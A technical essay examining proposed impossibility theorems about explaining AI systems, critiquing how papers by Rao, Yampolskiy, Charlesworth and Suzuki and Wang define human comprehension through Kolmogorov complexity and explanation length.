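# Formal limits on what humans can comprehend, as premises in proofs about explaining AI

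## What an assumption about human comprehension does in an impossibility proof

An impossibility theorem is a proof that nothing can meet a certain set of conditions. Several recent papers on explaining artificial intelligence offer such theorems, and each claims roughly that no explanation of a sufficiently complex AI system can be both faithful to the system and comprehensible to people. On the basis of its theorem, *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (Suzuki and Wang, 2026) argues that AI governance should proceed on the premise that explanations will always fall short of complete faithfulness. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) concludes that no regulatory framework can pursue unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can interpret and negligible error all at once.

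A proof of this kind needs a mathematical definition of "comprehensible", and there is no agreed definition. Each author therefore chooses a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for comprehensibility, and a threshold beyond which an explanation counts as incomprehensible. The theorem's value depends largely, and sometimes entirely, on that choice.

### Explanations and faithfulness

An explanation here means a text, diagram, program or simpler model that someone offers to a person as an account of why a system gives its outputs. The system is usually a neural network, and for language it is usually a transformer. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a list of numbers. In each of its layers, an operation called attention updates these lists with information from other tokens, and a small network then transforms each list separately.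 The model uses the final list to compute a probability for every possible next token. An automatic training procedure sets the weights, which are the numbers that determine all these operations. Large models have billions of weights.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that a researcher with full access to a model can read every weight, repeat any run exactly and change any intermediate number, and still not understand the system.

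An explanation is faithful when it agrees with what the system does, exactly or within a stated error. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) separates faithfulness from plausibility because a fluent explanation can convince readers and still miss the computations that produced the output.

Agreement also comes in a weaker and a stronger kind. Suppose a small system takes twenty bits (zeros or ones) and outputs their parity, which is 1 if the number of ones is odd and 0 if it is even. An engineer could build it as a running tally that flips whenever a one arrives, or as a stored table with an answer for every possible input. A person who knows only that the system outputs parity can predict every output of either machine, but not what happens when someone changes its internal state. Flipping the tally halfway through a run makes the output wrong whatever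 the input, whereas changing one cell of the table makes it wrong for only one input.

A causal explanation is one that correctly predicts what happens when someone changes parts of the internal computation. The two parity machines need different causal explanations, although they compute the same function. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use "behavioural faithfulness" for agreement with the outputs and "explanatory faithfulness" for agreement with the internal steps. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) makes the causal requirement checkable by requiring that the explanation's relevance scores predict the observed effects of a stated family of interventions, within a stated tolerance.

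Post-hoc explanations, such as a ranking of the words that most affected an answer, come from a separate method applied to a finished model. Such an explanation may or may not be causal, and one has to test it to find out. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) discusses a tool that describes a model's internal states in words. If the tool describes a state as the model deciding to soften bad news, the test is to alter that state and see whether the bad news comes out harsher.

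### The form of the theorems

Write M for the system, F(M) for the set of explanations faithful to M, and H for the set of explanations that humans can comprehend. The theorems at issue have the form

H ∩ F(M) = ∅

or in words, no explanation in H is faithful to M. Engineers can supply M, and F(M) has definitions like the ones above. That leaves H, and the assumption that fixes it is the comprehensibility premise.

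The literature is much less definite about H. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) calls the complexity of an explanation more elusive than its faithfulness, because complexity depends on the interpreter's frame of reference. *Explanation Beyond Intuition* (2025) defines an explainable model as one with an accurate representation, in a language its audience can understand, that meets its purpose, but gives no condition for when an audience understands. Rao does give a condition, defining H as the set of functions whose Kolmogorov complexity (the length in bits of the shortest program that computes the function) is at most some number k, where k represents "the cognitive capacity available for understanding the function".

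With H in that form, the simplest impossibility result has a two-line proof. Suppose the AI system computes a function f of complexity greater than k. Any function that agrees with f on every input is f, so it has the same complexity and lies outside H. The proof is valid, but only the remark about cognitive capacity connects it to human beings.

Parity shows what can go wrong with such a remark. One sentence describes the function completely, and so does a table with one row for each input. For 20-bit inputs, the table has 2^20, or 1,048,576, rows, and reading it at one row per second would take about twelve days without a break. The sentence and the table agree on every input, so they are equally faithful to the system's behaviour, but the sentence is easier to comprehend. Kolmogorov complexity doesn't capture this difference because it is a property of the function, and parity has the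 same low value however it is written down. Parity is therefore in Rao's class for any reasonable k, even when a person has only the table to read.

*Mathematical Informatics* (2026) makes a similar point about neural networks. The complete sequence of a network's matrices fully describes its computation, but it should not in general count as informative. It treats explainability as an intensional property, one that depends on how a description is put together as well as on what it describes.

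Suzuki and Wang treat explanations as strings of characters and limit their length, so their limit distinguishes the sentence describing parity from the parity table. They address the objection that a long text can be easy to understand if it is regular, such as the digits 01 repeated a million times. They reply that any such text has a short equivalent, in this case a one-line loop, so if no short faithful text exists, no long, regular one does either. This reply works for an impossibility proof, but it would be a poor basis for recommending explanations, since the parity table also has a short equivalent and is still unreadable.

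### Two ways to get an empty theorem

An impossibility result is trivially true when it follows from the chosen limit alone, however the system is organised inside. Suppose someone reasons that people can hold about seven items in mind, and so counts an explanation as comprehensible only if the system it describes has at most seven weights. Then no language model has a comprehensible explanation. But the proof depends only on the number of weights, so it also applies to a network whose million weights are all zero, which anyone can understand because it outputs zero for every input.

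The opposite failure is an impossibility claim that is trivially false because some object meets the limit and is faithful, though nobody would say that a person who had it understood the system. Let H be the set of all programs under a hundred lines, and let M be a network whose billion weights came from a random-number generator with a known starting value. About twenty lines of code, giving the architecture, the generator and the starting value, reproduce M exactly, including its response to any intervention. H therefore contains a faithful explanation and the impossibility claim is false, but a reader of the code still has no idea why M gives one output rather than another.

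Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, observe that fewer than 100 lines of code define a network that can learn to recognise objects. Students learn to understand those lines, but they think nobody grasps how the trained network tells a cat from a dog. The code alone does not faithfully explain the trained network, because an explanation also needs the training images, which add a great deal of data. The code would still pass a comprehension limit that counted only its lines.

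### Necessary and sufficient conditions

Let C be the set of explanations that people really can comprehend. Nobody knows how to define C, so mathematicians substitute H for it. How good a substitute H has to be depends on what they want to prove.

An impossibility proof only needs to assume that every explanation in C, the set people can comprehend, is also in H, the set that meets the formal limit. Then if no explanation in H is faithful, none in C is. H can also include explanations that no one could comprehend, which makes the theorem harder to prove but stronger. The limit can therefore be very loose. For example, a theorem that assumed only that no one can comprehend a text that takes longer than a lifetime to read would need very little psychology. Suzuki and Wang explicitly take this approach. They don't define interpretability, but assume only that an interpretable explanation cannot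 be too long. They then argue that, for a good model in a complex environment, no short explanation is completely faithful.

A faithful member of H proves that a comprehensible explanation exists only if everything in H is comprehensible, meaning that meeting the limit is sufficient for comprehension. Shortness is not sufficient. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that a zip file is shorter than the original but generally no easier to understand. Lillicrap and Kording call compactness necessary, so far at least, for meaningful understanding, but they also report that image-recognition networks compressed to about 100,000 parameters are still not understandable in any meaningful sense.

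Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture, in their Principle of Explanatory Optimism, that humans can understand the algorithms that generalising networks learn. Proving this would require a sufficient condition for comprehension, which is much more than any impossibility theorem needs.

Enlarging H lets in more objects like the twenty-line program, and a single faithful one makes the formal statement false, even when the intended claim about C is true. The limit in an impossibility theorem should therefore admit everything people can comprehend but exclude descriptions that are short, faithful and useless. The seven-weight limit is too narrow because it excludes the perfectly good explanation "all the weights are zero".

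### Yampolskiy's claims of 2019

An influential informal version of the argument has no explicit H. *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2019) gives several arguments for two claims about advanced AI, chiefly superintelligent systems acting in new and unrestricted domains. Unexplainability is the claim that for certain decisions no explanation is both 100% accurate and comprehensible. Incomprehensibility is the claim that for certain decisions no human can completely understand any 100% accurate explanation. The two claims are nearly equivalent, though the first is about giving an explanation and the second is about understanding one.

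Whether a network's decisions have a short, accurate explanation depends on how it combines its features, not just on how many it uses. Yampolskiy argues from size, using the example of a network that decides on mortgages and might weigh a hundred features of each applicant. He writes that an explanation with all hundred features and their weights would not be very useful, and that one mentioning only the top two would be inaccurate. But in parity, all twenty bits always matter, so an explanation that omits any of them fails, and a single sentence still covers them all.

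A related argument treats explanation as lossless compression. An explanation has to be simpler than the full model while keeping everything relevant to the decision, and no method can shorten every string, because there are 2^N strings of N bits and only 2^N − 1 shorter ones. This proves that some strings are incompressible, but not that any particular AI decision is among them. An incompressible string can also be easy to take in. The record of ten coin tosses may have no shorter description, yet anyone can read it at a glance. Yampolskiy anticipates that an AI might limit itself to decisions it can explain, and replies that it would then decide less well.

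Another argument takes the ideal explanation of a decision to be a proof that the decision is correct, as when a chess program justifies a queen sacrifice by showing that it forces checkmate in twelve moves. By Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, some true statements of arithmetic have no proof in a given formal system, so on this view some decisions will have no explanation. I think the word "explanation" has changed its meaning in this argument.

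The forced checkmate shows that the sacrifice was right, but not how the program found it. For any finite computation, the record of its steps is a faithful account of how it reached its result. It remains open whether a person can follow that record, and Gödel's theorem has no bearing on that question. Yampolskiy also concedes that translating decisions into mathematical conjectures does not necessarily preserve what the decisions are about.

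The paper's remaining arguments concern human ability. The first is that nobody has ever tested at an IQ above 250, so any concept that requires a higher IQ is out of reach. The second is that human short-term memory holds about seven units, while a machine's holds billions. The third is that a human can never fully understand a mind with more possible states than a human mind. The same reasoning would imply that nobody can fully understand a mechanical counter with enough digits to have more states than any brain, but people do understand such counters. The paper also gives no method for finding what IQ a given explanation requires.

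Yampolskiy's arguments all have the same gap. He makes it plausible that an accurate explanation would be very long, incompressible, or hard to prove, then infers that no human could comprehend it. The paper doesn't support that inference, because it never defines comprehension or gives even a necessary condition for it. Its literature review quotes a proposal to use inspection time as a proxy for comprehension, but none of the arguments use it.

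### What Charlesworth's theorem adds

Yampolskiy also appeals to a rigorously proved theorem about halting problems, which are questions of whether a given program ever stops. *The Comprehensibility Theorem and the Foundations of Artificial Intelligence* (Charlesworth, 2014) presents this 2006 result to AI researchers. Let A be any agent, human or artificial, and let S be a program that tries to solve halting problems. Here, deducing something means producing a formal proof of it. If A can correctly deduce certain properties related to S's correctness, then A can correctly deduce that S lacks A's own capability for solving halting problems. These properties include, for every program P, whether S answers wrongly about P.

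In the proof, Charlesworth constructs a contrary program, S′, from S. If S answers that S′ runs for ever, S′ stops. If S answers that S′ stops, or gives no answer, S′ runs for ever. So S never correctly answers whether S′ stops. An agent that can prove what S does with S′ can also prove the correct answer, and so solve a halting problem that S cannot.

It follows that S is not an accurate simulation of A. To draw a conclusion about understanding, Charlesworth needs a further assumption, that fully understanding a phenomenon requires, among other things, being able to make deductions about a program that accurately simulates it. He calls this Knuth's Thesis, after the computer scientist Donald Knuth, and neither accepts nor rejects it. If the thesis is true, no agent can fully understand itself.

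Yampolskiy infers that a system that does not comprehend itself could not explain itself, and lists Charlesworth's theorem as support for the incomprehensibility of AI. Yet Charlesworth finds that the theorem appears to restrict only self-comprehension. *Definitively Identifying an Inherent Limitation to Actual Cognition* (Charlesworth, 2019) later restates the theorem and brings in AI as a system that would accurately simulate the people trying to understand it.

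The theorem's contrapositive implies that A cannot make all the required deductions about a program that correctly settles every halting problem A can settle, and a superintelligence might be such a program. But these deductions are a poor test of comprehension. A child can understand a program that answers "it stops" to every question, yet proving, for every P, whether that answer is wrong would solve the halting problem in full, which no computer can do. An impossibility proof needs a necessary condition for comprehension, and this standard is not one. Charlesworth notes that the correctness requirement could be greatly reduced, and the proof does depend only on the single input S′. With that reduced requirement, A fails to prove only one fact about one contrived program, which is a weak sense of failing to comprehend S.

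The table of results in Brcic and Yampolskiy's *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) lists Charlesworth's theorem as proven and both of the 2019 claims as not proven. Brcic and Yampolskiy also acknowledge that the incomprehensibility claim defines understanding only vaguely, as proof-checking. The measurable candidates for a better definition fall into four groups: the length of the explanation, the number of units a person must hold in mind, how well the person can predict the model (simulatability), and the time the person needs to check the explanation.

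## Description length as the limit

A limit on the length of explanations needs a rule for measuring length, because the same explanation can be written in a line or a page. Kolmogorov complexity provides one by measuring the length of the shortest program that produces a given output, and Rao bases a theory of explanation on it. The theory's central theorem restates the definition of Kolmogorov complexity. Another theorem, about random functions, goes beyond the definition, but it is false as stated and needs a lower threshold.

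### Kolmogorov complexity

In symbols, with U for a universal machine, meaning a computer that can run every possible program, the complexity of a function g is

K(g) = min { |p| : U(p, x) = g(x) for every input x }

where |p| is the length of the program p in bits. Any program that computes g puts a ceiling on K(g). In Python, `lambda x:bin(x).count('1')%2` computes the parity of a number's binary digits in 28 characters, so on a machine that runs Python the complexity of parity is at most 224 bits. A stored table of answers works for any function at all. For a function from 20 bits to one bit, the table takes 1,048,576 bits.

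Most functions have no description much shorter than the full table of their outputs. There are 2^i programs of i bits, so at most 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^k = 2^(k+1) − 1 functions have a program of k bits or fewer. There are 2^1,048,576 functions from 20 bits to one bit. Programs of up to a million bits, about 95% of the length of the table, therefore compute fewer than one in 2^48,000 of these functions.

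K(g) also depends on the machine U. Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff (2004), in *Is Randomness "native" to Computer Science?*, prove the invariance theorem, which limits that dependence. They number all possible machines and build U to read e zeros, then a one, then a program for machine number e. If machine e computes a function with an m-bit program, U can compute it with m + e + 1 bits. The extra e + 1 bits don't depend on the function. So the complexities on any two universal machines differ by at most a fixed amount. In practice this amount is the length of an interpreter, a program that lets one machine run the other's programs.

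No program can compute K for every object. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (Bédard, 2025) approaches this through Berry's paradox, in which the phrase "The smallest number that cannot be described by twenty syllables or less" itself describes that number in 19 syllables. Replacing syllables with programs turns the paradox into a proof. If some program could compute K, a slightly longer one could go through all strings in order and print the first whose complexity exceeds a billion bits. That program would describe the string in far fewer than a billion bits, which contradicts the string's complexity.

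Gregory Chaitin made a similar argument about proofs. For any sound system of axioms there is a number L, roughly the length of a program that checks proofs in the system, such that nobody can prove from those axioms that a particular object has complexity above L. Compressing the file of a trained network's weights gives an upper bound on the network's complexity, but nobody can prove a lower bound above L from those axioms.

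### The interpretability class and the error function

Rao treats an AI system as a function f and an explanation as a function g that approximates it. The interpretability class I_k is the set of functions g with K(g) ≤ k. By the count above, it has at most 2^(k+1) − 1 members.

Error needs a distance between outputs. For a classifier that answers yes or no, the distance is 0 when two answers match and 1 when they differ. The worst-case error of g is its largest distance from f on any input, and the expected error is the average distance over inputs from some distribution D. The explanation error function

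ε_f(k) = min { error of g : g in I_k }

gives the smallest error that any explanation of at most k bits can achieve.

The two kinds of error give this function very different shapes. With worst-case error and a yes-or-no classifier, ε_f(k) equals 1 for every k below K(f) and drops to 0 at K(f), because even one wrong answer in a trillion makes the error 1. With expected error, the function can fall gradually, because a short explanation that is nearly always right has an expected error near 0.

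### The Complexity Gap Theorem

Rao's main result, the Complexity Gap Theorem, is that if K(g) < K(f) − c, for a constant c that depends only on the machine, then f(x) ≠ g(x) for at least one input x. The proof is the same as before. If g agreed with f on every input, they would be the same function, so the shortest program for g would also compute f, and K(f) could not exceed K(g). The constant c is unnecessary, since the proof also holds with c = 0. The proof uses only the fact that equal functions have equal complexity, so it would work for any number determined by the function. For example, a function that answers "yes" to 500 inputs must differ somewhere from one that answers "yes" to 400, but that is not a limit on explanation.

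The theorem's conclusion also holds when an explanation agrees with the function on almost every input. Suppose we reverse the answer of 20-bit parity on 1,000 inputs chosen at random. Specifying which 1,000 of the 1,048,576 inputs were changed takes about 11,500 bits, so for nearly every choice the altered function's complexity exceeds that of plain parity by more than 11,000 bits. By the theorem, plain parity is not a perfect explanation of the altered function, but it still gives the right answer on 99.9% of inputs.

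Under a companion theorem, which Rao calls the error-complexity trade-off, the error for every k below K(f) − c is at least the smallest distance between a correct output and any other output. The proof applies only to worst-case error. The bound contains neither k nor K(f), so it does not describe a trade-off. For a classifier, it is 1 no matter how many bits short the explanation is.

### The regulatory impossibility theorem

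Rao uses these two results to argue that no regulation can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, interpretable explanations and negligible error. The proof uses k_human for the complexity a person can cope with and considers a model with K(f) far above it. Every explanation within k_human then has some error. Rao then asserts that this error becomes non-negligible as the gap between K(f) and k_human grows.

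That last step doesn't follow, because the bound it cites does not grow with the gap. For a model that outputs real numbers, the bound is zero, since there are always other numbers arbitrarily close to the correct one. Average error doesn't have to rise with the gap either. If parity is again reversed on 1,000 random inputs, but the inputs are 40 bits long, the list of exceptions takes about 31,500 bits, nearly three times as many as before, while plain parity is wrong on only about one input in a billion.

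Rao applies the theorems to Article 13 of the EU's AI Act, which covers high-risk systems, and suggests that a much simpler explanation of a complex model must have substantial error. The theorems show only that such an explanation must be wrong on at least one input. That would matter to a regulator who required perfect agreement on every conceivable input, but not to one who accepted an error rate of one in a thousand.

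The proof also needs a link between capability and complexity. Rao says that the complexity of a model with unrestricted capabilities can be arbitrarily large, but the argument needs it to be large in the systems that regulators care about. AlphaZero, a game-playing program discussed in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), is a highly capable system with low complexity. It reached superhuman strength with no human data, using only the rules of the game and a learning algorithm, both simple to describe. Its networks are large, but a short program containing the rules, the algorithm and the starting value of the random-number generator reproduces them exactly, so their Kolmogorov complexity is small. Finzi and colleagues take this as a sign that algorithmic information theory does not capture what AlphaZero learned.

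AlphaZero is superhuman, but a short training program can reproduce it, just as a twenty-line program can reproduce a random network. If k_human is at least the length of the training program, AlphaZero's function belongs to the interpretability class and has zero error. The impossibility claim is then false for this system, but only trivially, because the training program doesn't explain why AlphaZero prefers one move to another. (The program would also have to repeat the whole training before giving its first answer, but K doesn't count running time.) Systems that learn from large bodies of human text don't have such an obvious short description, because the description would have to include the text. Rao's proof doesn't link the complexity of a system's environment to the length of a faithful explanation, but Suzuki and Wang prove an inequality that does.

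The policy part of Rao's paper makes the problem worse by using the threshold in the other direction, treating low complexity as sufficient for comprehension. It calls a regulatory requirement feasible when some function of complexity at most k_max is accurate enough, where k_max is a reasonable cognitive or computational limit. By that standard, a company could meet a demand for a perfect explanation of AlphaZero by handing over the training code.

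Applying the result to a particular model requires proving that K(f) exceeds k_human. By Chaitin's theorem, no such proof exists for any model if k_human is larger than the number L for the axioms in use. Counting still shows that functions of very high complexity exist, but not that a given company's model computes one.

### What a bound on average error adds

A useful impossibility theorem would establish how often a short explanation must be wrong, as a lower bound on expected error does. Such a bound can't follow from the definition of K alone. For example, parity with 1,000 exceptions is a complex function, but parity itself is a short and nearly perfect explanation of it. A proof therefore has to use a property of f that makes it hard to approximate.

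The bound also depends on which inputs occur. Rao states a lemma that ε_f(k) is above zero for every k below K(f), for both worst-case and expected error. This is false for expected error. If f is parity on all inputs that occur and a random function on the rest, its complexity can be very high, yet parity explains it with zero expected error. Rao argues in the proof that a simple program plus a list of corrections for the remaining inputs would be shorter than the shortest description of f, but the list alone can be as long as that description. Most strings of characters are not sentences that anyone would type, so a language model's behaviour on inputs that never occur could account for much of its complexity.

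No general formula converts a gap in complexity into an average error. The answers of a yes-or-no function f on n bits can be written as one string of 2^n bits. Under the uniform distribution, ε_f(k) is essentially the smallest share of wrong bits in any approximation of that string that can be described in at most k bits. Vereshchagin and Vitányi call this the string's distortion-rate function in *Rate Distortion and Denoising of Individual Data Using Kolmogorov complexity*, and they prove that its curve can take almost any shape within mild constraints. In one of their examples, doubling the permitted share of errors from a sixth to a third barely shortens the description.

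### The theorem about random functions

Rao does bound the average error for a function chosen uniformly at random from all functions that take n bits to one bit. According to the theorem, with probability at least 1 − 2^(−n), every explanation of up to about 2^n − n bits is wrong on at least a quarter of the inputs.

The proof starts correctly. Write N = 2^n for the number of inputs. A fixed explanation g agrees with a random f on each input with probability 1/2, like a coin toss. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far a sum of independent tosses strays from its average, gives a probability of at most e^(−N/8) that g is right on three quarters of the inputs or more. To cover all explanations at once, Rao adds up these probabilities over the whole class I_k, a step known as the union bound. The total chance that any of them does so well is below

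2^(k+1) × e^(−N/8) = 2^(k + 1 − 0.1803 N)

because e^(−N/8) is the same as 2^(−0.1803 N). For this to be small, k has to stay below about 0.18 N. Rao instead sets k close to N and says that the second factor shrinks fast enough to outweigh the first. It doesn't. The exponent is then about +0.82 N, and the "probability" has an upper bound vastly greater than 1, which says nothing.

For n = 20 the argument supports thresholds up to about 189,000 bits. The stated theorem allows 1,048,556 bits, less a constant.

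A simple program refutes the theorem as stated, so no better proof could fix it. The program stores the first 900,000 answers of f in a table. For the remaining 148,576 inputs, it always gives whichever answer is right more often, which takes one more bit to record. At most half of those answers, or 74,288, are wrong, so the program errs on at most about 7% of all 1,048,576 inputs. Even with the few instructions needed to read the table, it is far shorter than the stated limit. According to the theorem, nearly all functions have no such program, but this construction works for every function. The failure gets worse as n grows, because a program of 2^n − n bits can store all but a vanishing share of the answers.

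The true threshold comes from rate-distortion theory, the part of information theory that deals with how many bits an approximation of a given quality requires. It uses the binary entropy function

H(δ) = δ log₂(1/δ) + (1 − δ) log₂(1/(1 − δ))

About 2^(N·H(δ)) functions differ from a given g on at most a share δ of the inputs. There are 2^N functions in all, so it takes at least about 2^(N(1 − H(δ))) different explanations to come that close to every function, and most functions need an explanation of about N(1 − H(δ)) bits. Results of Vereshchagin and Vitányi imply that this many bits is also enough for any function, up to a small correction. For δ = 1/4 and 20-bit inputs, N(1 − H(δ)) is about 0.189N, or roughly 198,000 bits, so the 189,000 from the union bound is within 5% of the best possible. By the same formula, the best program as long as the table of 900,000 answers errs on only about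 2% of inputs, so the table is a crude approximation.

Rao also connects explanation to rate-distortion theory, remarking that the complexity needed for error δ is at least the rate-distortion function of f. But Claude Shannon's original rate-distortion function describes an average over random data. Vereshchagin and Vitányi show that individual objects can differ greatly from it, so the formula with H(δ) is a reliable lower bound only for functions that are close to random.

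The theorem is nearly as strong after the correction. A text of 189,000 bits, at eight bits a character, is about 4,000 English words, which a person could read in twenty minutes. But the threshold doubles with each additional input bit, and at 40 bits it is about 25 gigabytes, more than anyone could read in a lifetime. For a random function of 40 bits, no explanation that a person could read would be right on even three quarters of the inputs. This impossibility result assumes only that people can't read 25 gigabytes, and the error is large enough to matter in practice.

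The bounds for smooth functions need a similar correction. A function is L-Lipschitz if its output never changes by more than L times the distance the input moves. Rao claims that for any such function of d variables, every explanation of at most k bits has a worst-case error at least on the order of L/2^(k/d). The claim fails for the function that always outputs zero, which is L-Lipschitz and has a very short, perfect explanation. The proof assumes that a k-bit program can produce only about 2^(k+1) different output values, but even the tiny program that returns its input unchanged can produce infinitely many. Counting can show that some L-Lipschitz functions need a number of bits that grows exponentially with d, but not that a particular trained model is one of them.

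### Whether trained networks resemble random functions

Rao suggests that the random-function theorem matters for AI because complex systems may behave like random functions in certain regions of their input space. No network of realistic size can behave this way over its whole input space. A network with a billion 16-bit weights has a complexity of at most about 16 billion bits. Two tokens from a vocabulary of 131,072 take 34 bits to encode, and a typical yes-or-no function of 34 bits has a complexity of about 17 billion bits. A network of this size therefore cannot compute a typical yes-or-no function of even two tokens.

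Generalisation is further evidence against the comparison. A random function's answers on some inputs carry no information about its answers on others, so a system that predicts well on unseen inputs must have picked up some regularity. In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) studied this with the 2^128 Boolean functions of seven bits. They drew a small network's weights at random 100 million times and recorded which function each draw produced. Because K is uncomputable, they estimated complexity with a compression method from the Lempel-Ziv family.

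In the standard setting, a function's probability fell exponentially with its complexity. The fall was fast enough to cancel the much greater number of complex functions, so low and high levels of complexity came up about equally often. If every function had been equally likely, nearly all the draws would have been complex. Mingard and colleagues also trained networks on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the rest. The networks did well when the target function was simple and badly when it was very complex. A learner that chose at random among all functions fitting the training data did no better than chance.

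Earlier work had found the same bias. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) argues that the bias arises because the rule that maps weights to a function is simple, and reports no function that was both complex and highly probable. In *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019), the seven most probable functions in one class each copy one input bit.

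The bias towards simple functions varies in strength. When Mingard and colleagues used much larger random weights with a particular kind of artificial neuron, the network entered a chaotic regime, produced complex functions far more often, and generalised worse. They estimated that even then the simplest functions were about 10^25 times more probable than the average function. But these networks are tiny, and a language model could be simple compared with a random function and still have a complexity of billions of bits. Perhaps no explanation much shorter than the model approximates it well. Proving that would require a property of trained networks that could replace randomness in the theorem, and Rao doesn't supply one.

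### The constant and a threshold of human size

Rao says that the choice of universal machine changes complexity only by a constant, which becomes negligible for sufficiently complex functions. This is right when the constant is compared with K(f), which can grow without limit. But the theorems compare complexity with k_human, which must stay within the capacity of a human mind, so the constant may not be negligible there.

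The constant can be very large or quite small for trivial reasons, such as how a machine's number is written. In the proof of the invariance theorem above, programs for the millionth machine on the list need 1,000,001 extra bits. Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff describe a more compact way to write the number, which reduces this to 41 bits. Andrei Kolmogorov, whom they quote, expected "reasonable" machines to give complexity values that differ by hundreds of bits rather than tens of thousands. He thought this good enough to speak of the complexity of *War and Peace*, but doubted that anyone could single out one machine without being arbitrary.

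A few hundred bits make no difference to a novel, but they are as much as the whole Python program for parity, a function people certainly understand. *LT^2C^2* (2013) calls the choice of machine a fundamental problem for short sequences, since any given sequence has minimal complexity on some machine. *Calculating Kolmogorov Complexity from the Output Frequency Distributions of Small Turing Machines* (2012) warns that the constant added by changing machines can be arbitrarily large in practice and greatly affects the complexity of short strings.

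If we can choose any machine, we can make the theorem's impossibility claim true or false. Suppose machine A has a particular trained network built into it. If a program begins with a one, A runs the network, and if it begins with a zero, A runs the rest of the program on U. On A the network has a complexity of one bit, so it belongs to the interpretability class for every threshold of one bit or more, and the impossibility claim is trivially false for it. Now suppose machine B ignores every program that doesn't begin with a million zeros, and otherwise runs whatever follows those zeros on U. On B every function has a complexity of at least a million bits, including the function that always outputs zero. The interpretability class is therefore empty for any threshold below a million bits, and the impossibility claim is trivially true of every system.

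Both machines are universal, and the invariance theorem holds for both. Rao's definitions don't exclude them, though it is fair to call them unreasonable. A threshold in bits is meaningful only once the language used to count the bits is fixed. For a limit on human comprehension, the obvious candidate is the language in which people build up concepts, which only experiments can identify.

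## Shortness used only as a necessary condition

Suzuki and Wang assume only that a comprehensible explanation must be short, then ask how short it can be if it reproduces the AI's behaviour exactly. They compare an explanation with the outputs the model's task calls for, whereas Rao compares it with the model. Their paper dates from May 2026 and seems to have had no replies or revisions so far.

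### The four conditions

According to the theorem, four conditions cannot all hold together: the environment is complex, the AI performs well, the explanation is interpretable, and the explanation is completely faithful. The paper calls this a quadrilemma.

Dropping one condition can make the others easy to meet. In a talk on the paper, Suzuki and Wang describe a chatbot that answers every question with "I am an AI". It has a short and faithful explanation, but it performs badly. A system whose only task is to repeat the prompt can perform perfectly with a one-line explanation, because its environment is simple. For a good general chatbot, the source code and weights together are a completely faithful explanation, but nobody can interpret them.

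To make the conditions precise, they treat the AI as a table of probabilities, in which Q(y | x) is the probability that it gives output y for input x. They measure performance by the log-perplexity of the correct output, −log₂ Q(y | x), where lower is better. An AI that gives the correct output a probability of 1/1024 has a log-perplexity of 10 bits. Researchers often average this quantity over tokens, but here it covers the whole output.

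A string e is a completely faithful explanation if a fixed interpreter, which is itself a computer program, can recover every output's probability from e to any precision. Formally, for every output y and every whole number k,

|Interpret(e, k, y) − Q(y | x)| < 2^(−k)

The interpreter rules out meaningless labels. Without it, someone could number every model and offer "model 7" as an explanation, since the label identifies exactly one behaviour.

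The remaining condition needs a measure of the environment's complexity. Suzuki and Wang prove that the obvious choice, the Kolmogorov complexity of the true distribution of correct outputs, P, doesn't work. Moving a tiny amount of probability in a simple distribution from one output to another that has no short description makes the new distribution very complex, because anyone with a program for it can find the second output by looking for the change. Yet a model that uses the original distribution has a short explanation and predicts the new environment almost perfectly.

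They therefore use the average of C(y | x), the length in bits of the shortest program that prints the correct output y when given x.

### The inequality and its proof

For every AI, every input x and output y, and every completely faithful explanation e of the AI's behaviour on x, the theorem states that

−log₂ Q(y | x) + L|e| + 2 log₂(L|e| + 1) ≥ C(y | x) + c

Here |e| is the number of characters in the explanation and L is the most bits any character needs, which is 7 for plain English text. The constant c is negative and doesn't depend on the AI, the input or the output. Averaging both sides over the environment gives the same inequality for expected values. If correct outputs are complex on average, either the log-perplexity is high or the explanation is long.

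The proof shows how to turn an explanation into a program that prints y.

1. Place all possible outputs in a fixed order along the line from 0 to 1, and give each one a segment as wide as its probability.
2. Write down a binary fraction that lies inside y's segment. A segment of width 1/1024 needs about 10 digits, and in general −log₂ Q(y | x) + 4 digits are enough.
3. Combine the explanation, the fraction and a decoder into one program. The decoder uses the explanation to work out the segments again, and prints the output whose segment contains the fraction.

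Apart from the fixed parts, this program's length equals the left side of the inequality. The logarithmic term accounts for the bits that mark where the explanation ends and the fraction begins. No program that prints y from x can be shorter than C(y | x), so the inequality follows.

The method is Shannon–Fano–Elias coding, and the core of the result is a textbook bound, which *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) gives as K(x) ≤ −log P(x) + K(P), up to a constant. Suzuki and Wang make x the AI's output, condition on the input, and replace the shortest program for the distribution with the explanation. This application to explanations appears to be new.

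### Reading and memory

Limits on reading speed and memory support the assumption that a comprehensible explanation must be short. People read English nonfiction at about 238 words a minute, with 4.6 characters to a word. Suzuki and Wang calculate from this that someone reading day and night would get through about 4 billion bits a year. At that rate, a model with 7 billion 8-bit weights, or 56 billion bits, would take fourteen years to read, and one with a billion 16-bit weights would take four. The record for memorising pi is 70,000 digits, or at most 233,000 bits.

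The weights are therefore not an interpretable explanation. The inequality is still needed to determine whether a much shorter faithful one exists.

Their reply to the objection about long but regular texts is that any such text has a short equivalent. This fits the proof well, because the program in step 3 can store the explanation in compressed form and unpack it before use, which makes the constant slightly larger. The inequality therefore also holds for the explanation's compressed length, so padding or repetition makes no difference.

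### How long an explanation the inequality can force

Under the inequality, L|e| is at least C(y | x) minus the log-perplexity, ignoring small terms. But C(y | x) can't be much larger than the length of y. *Algorithmic Information Theory* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2008) explains that any string can be produced by a program that contains the string and an instruction to print it. So the inequality never requires an explanation much longer than the output.

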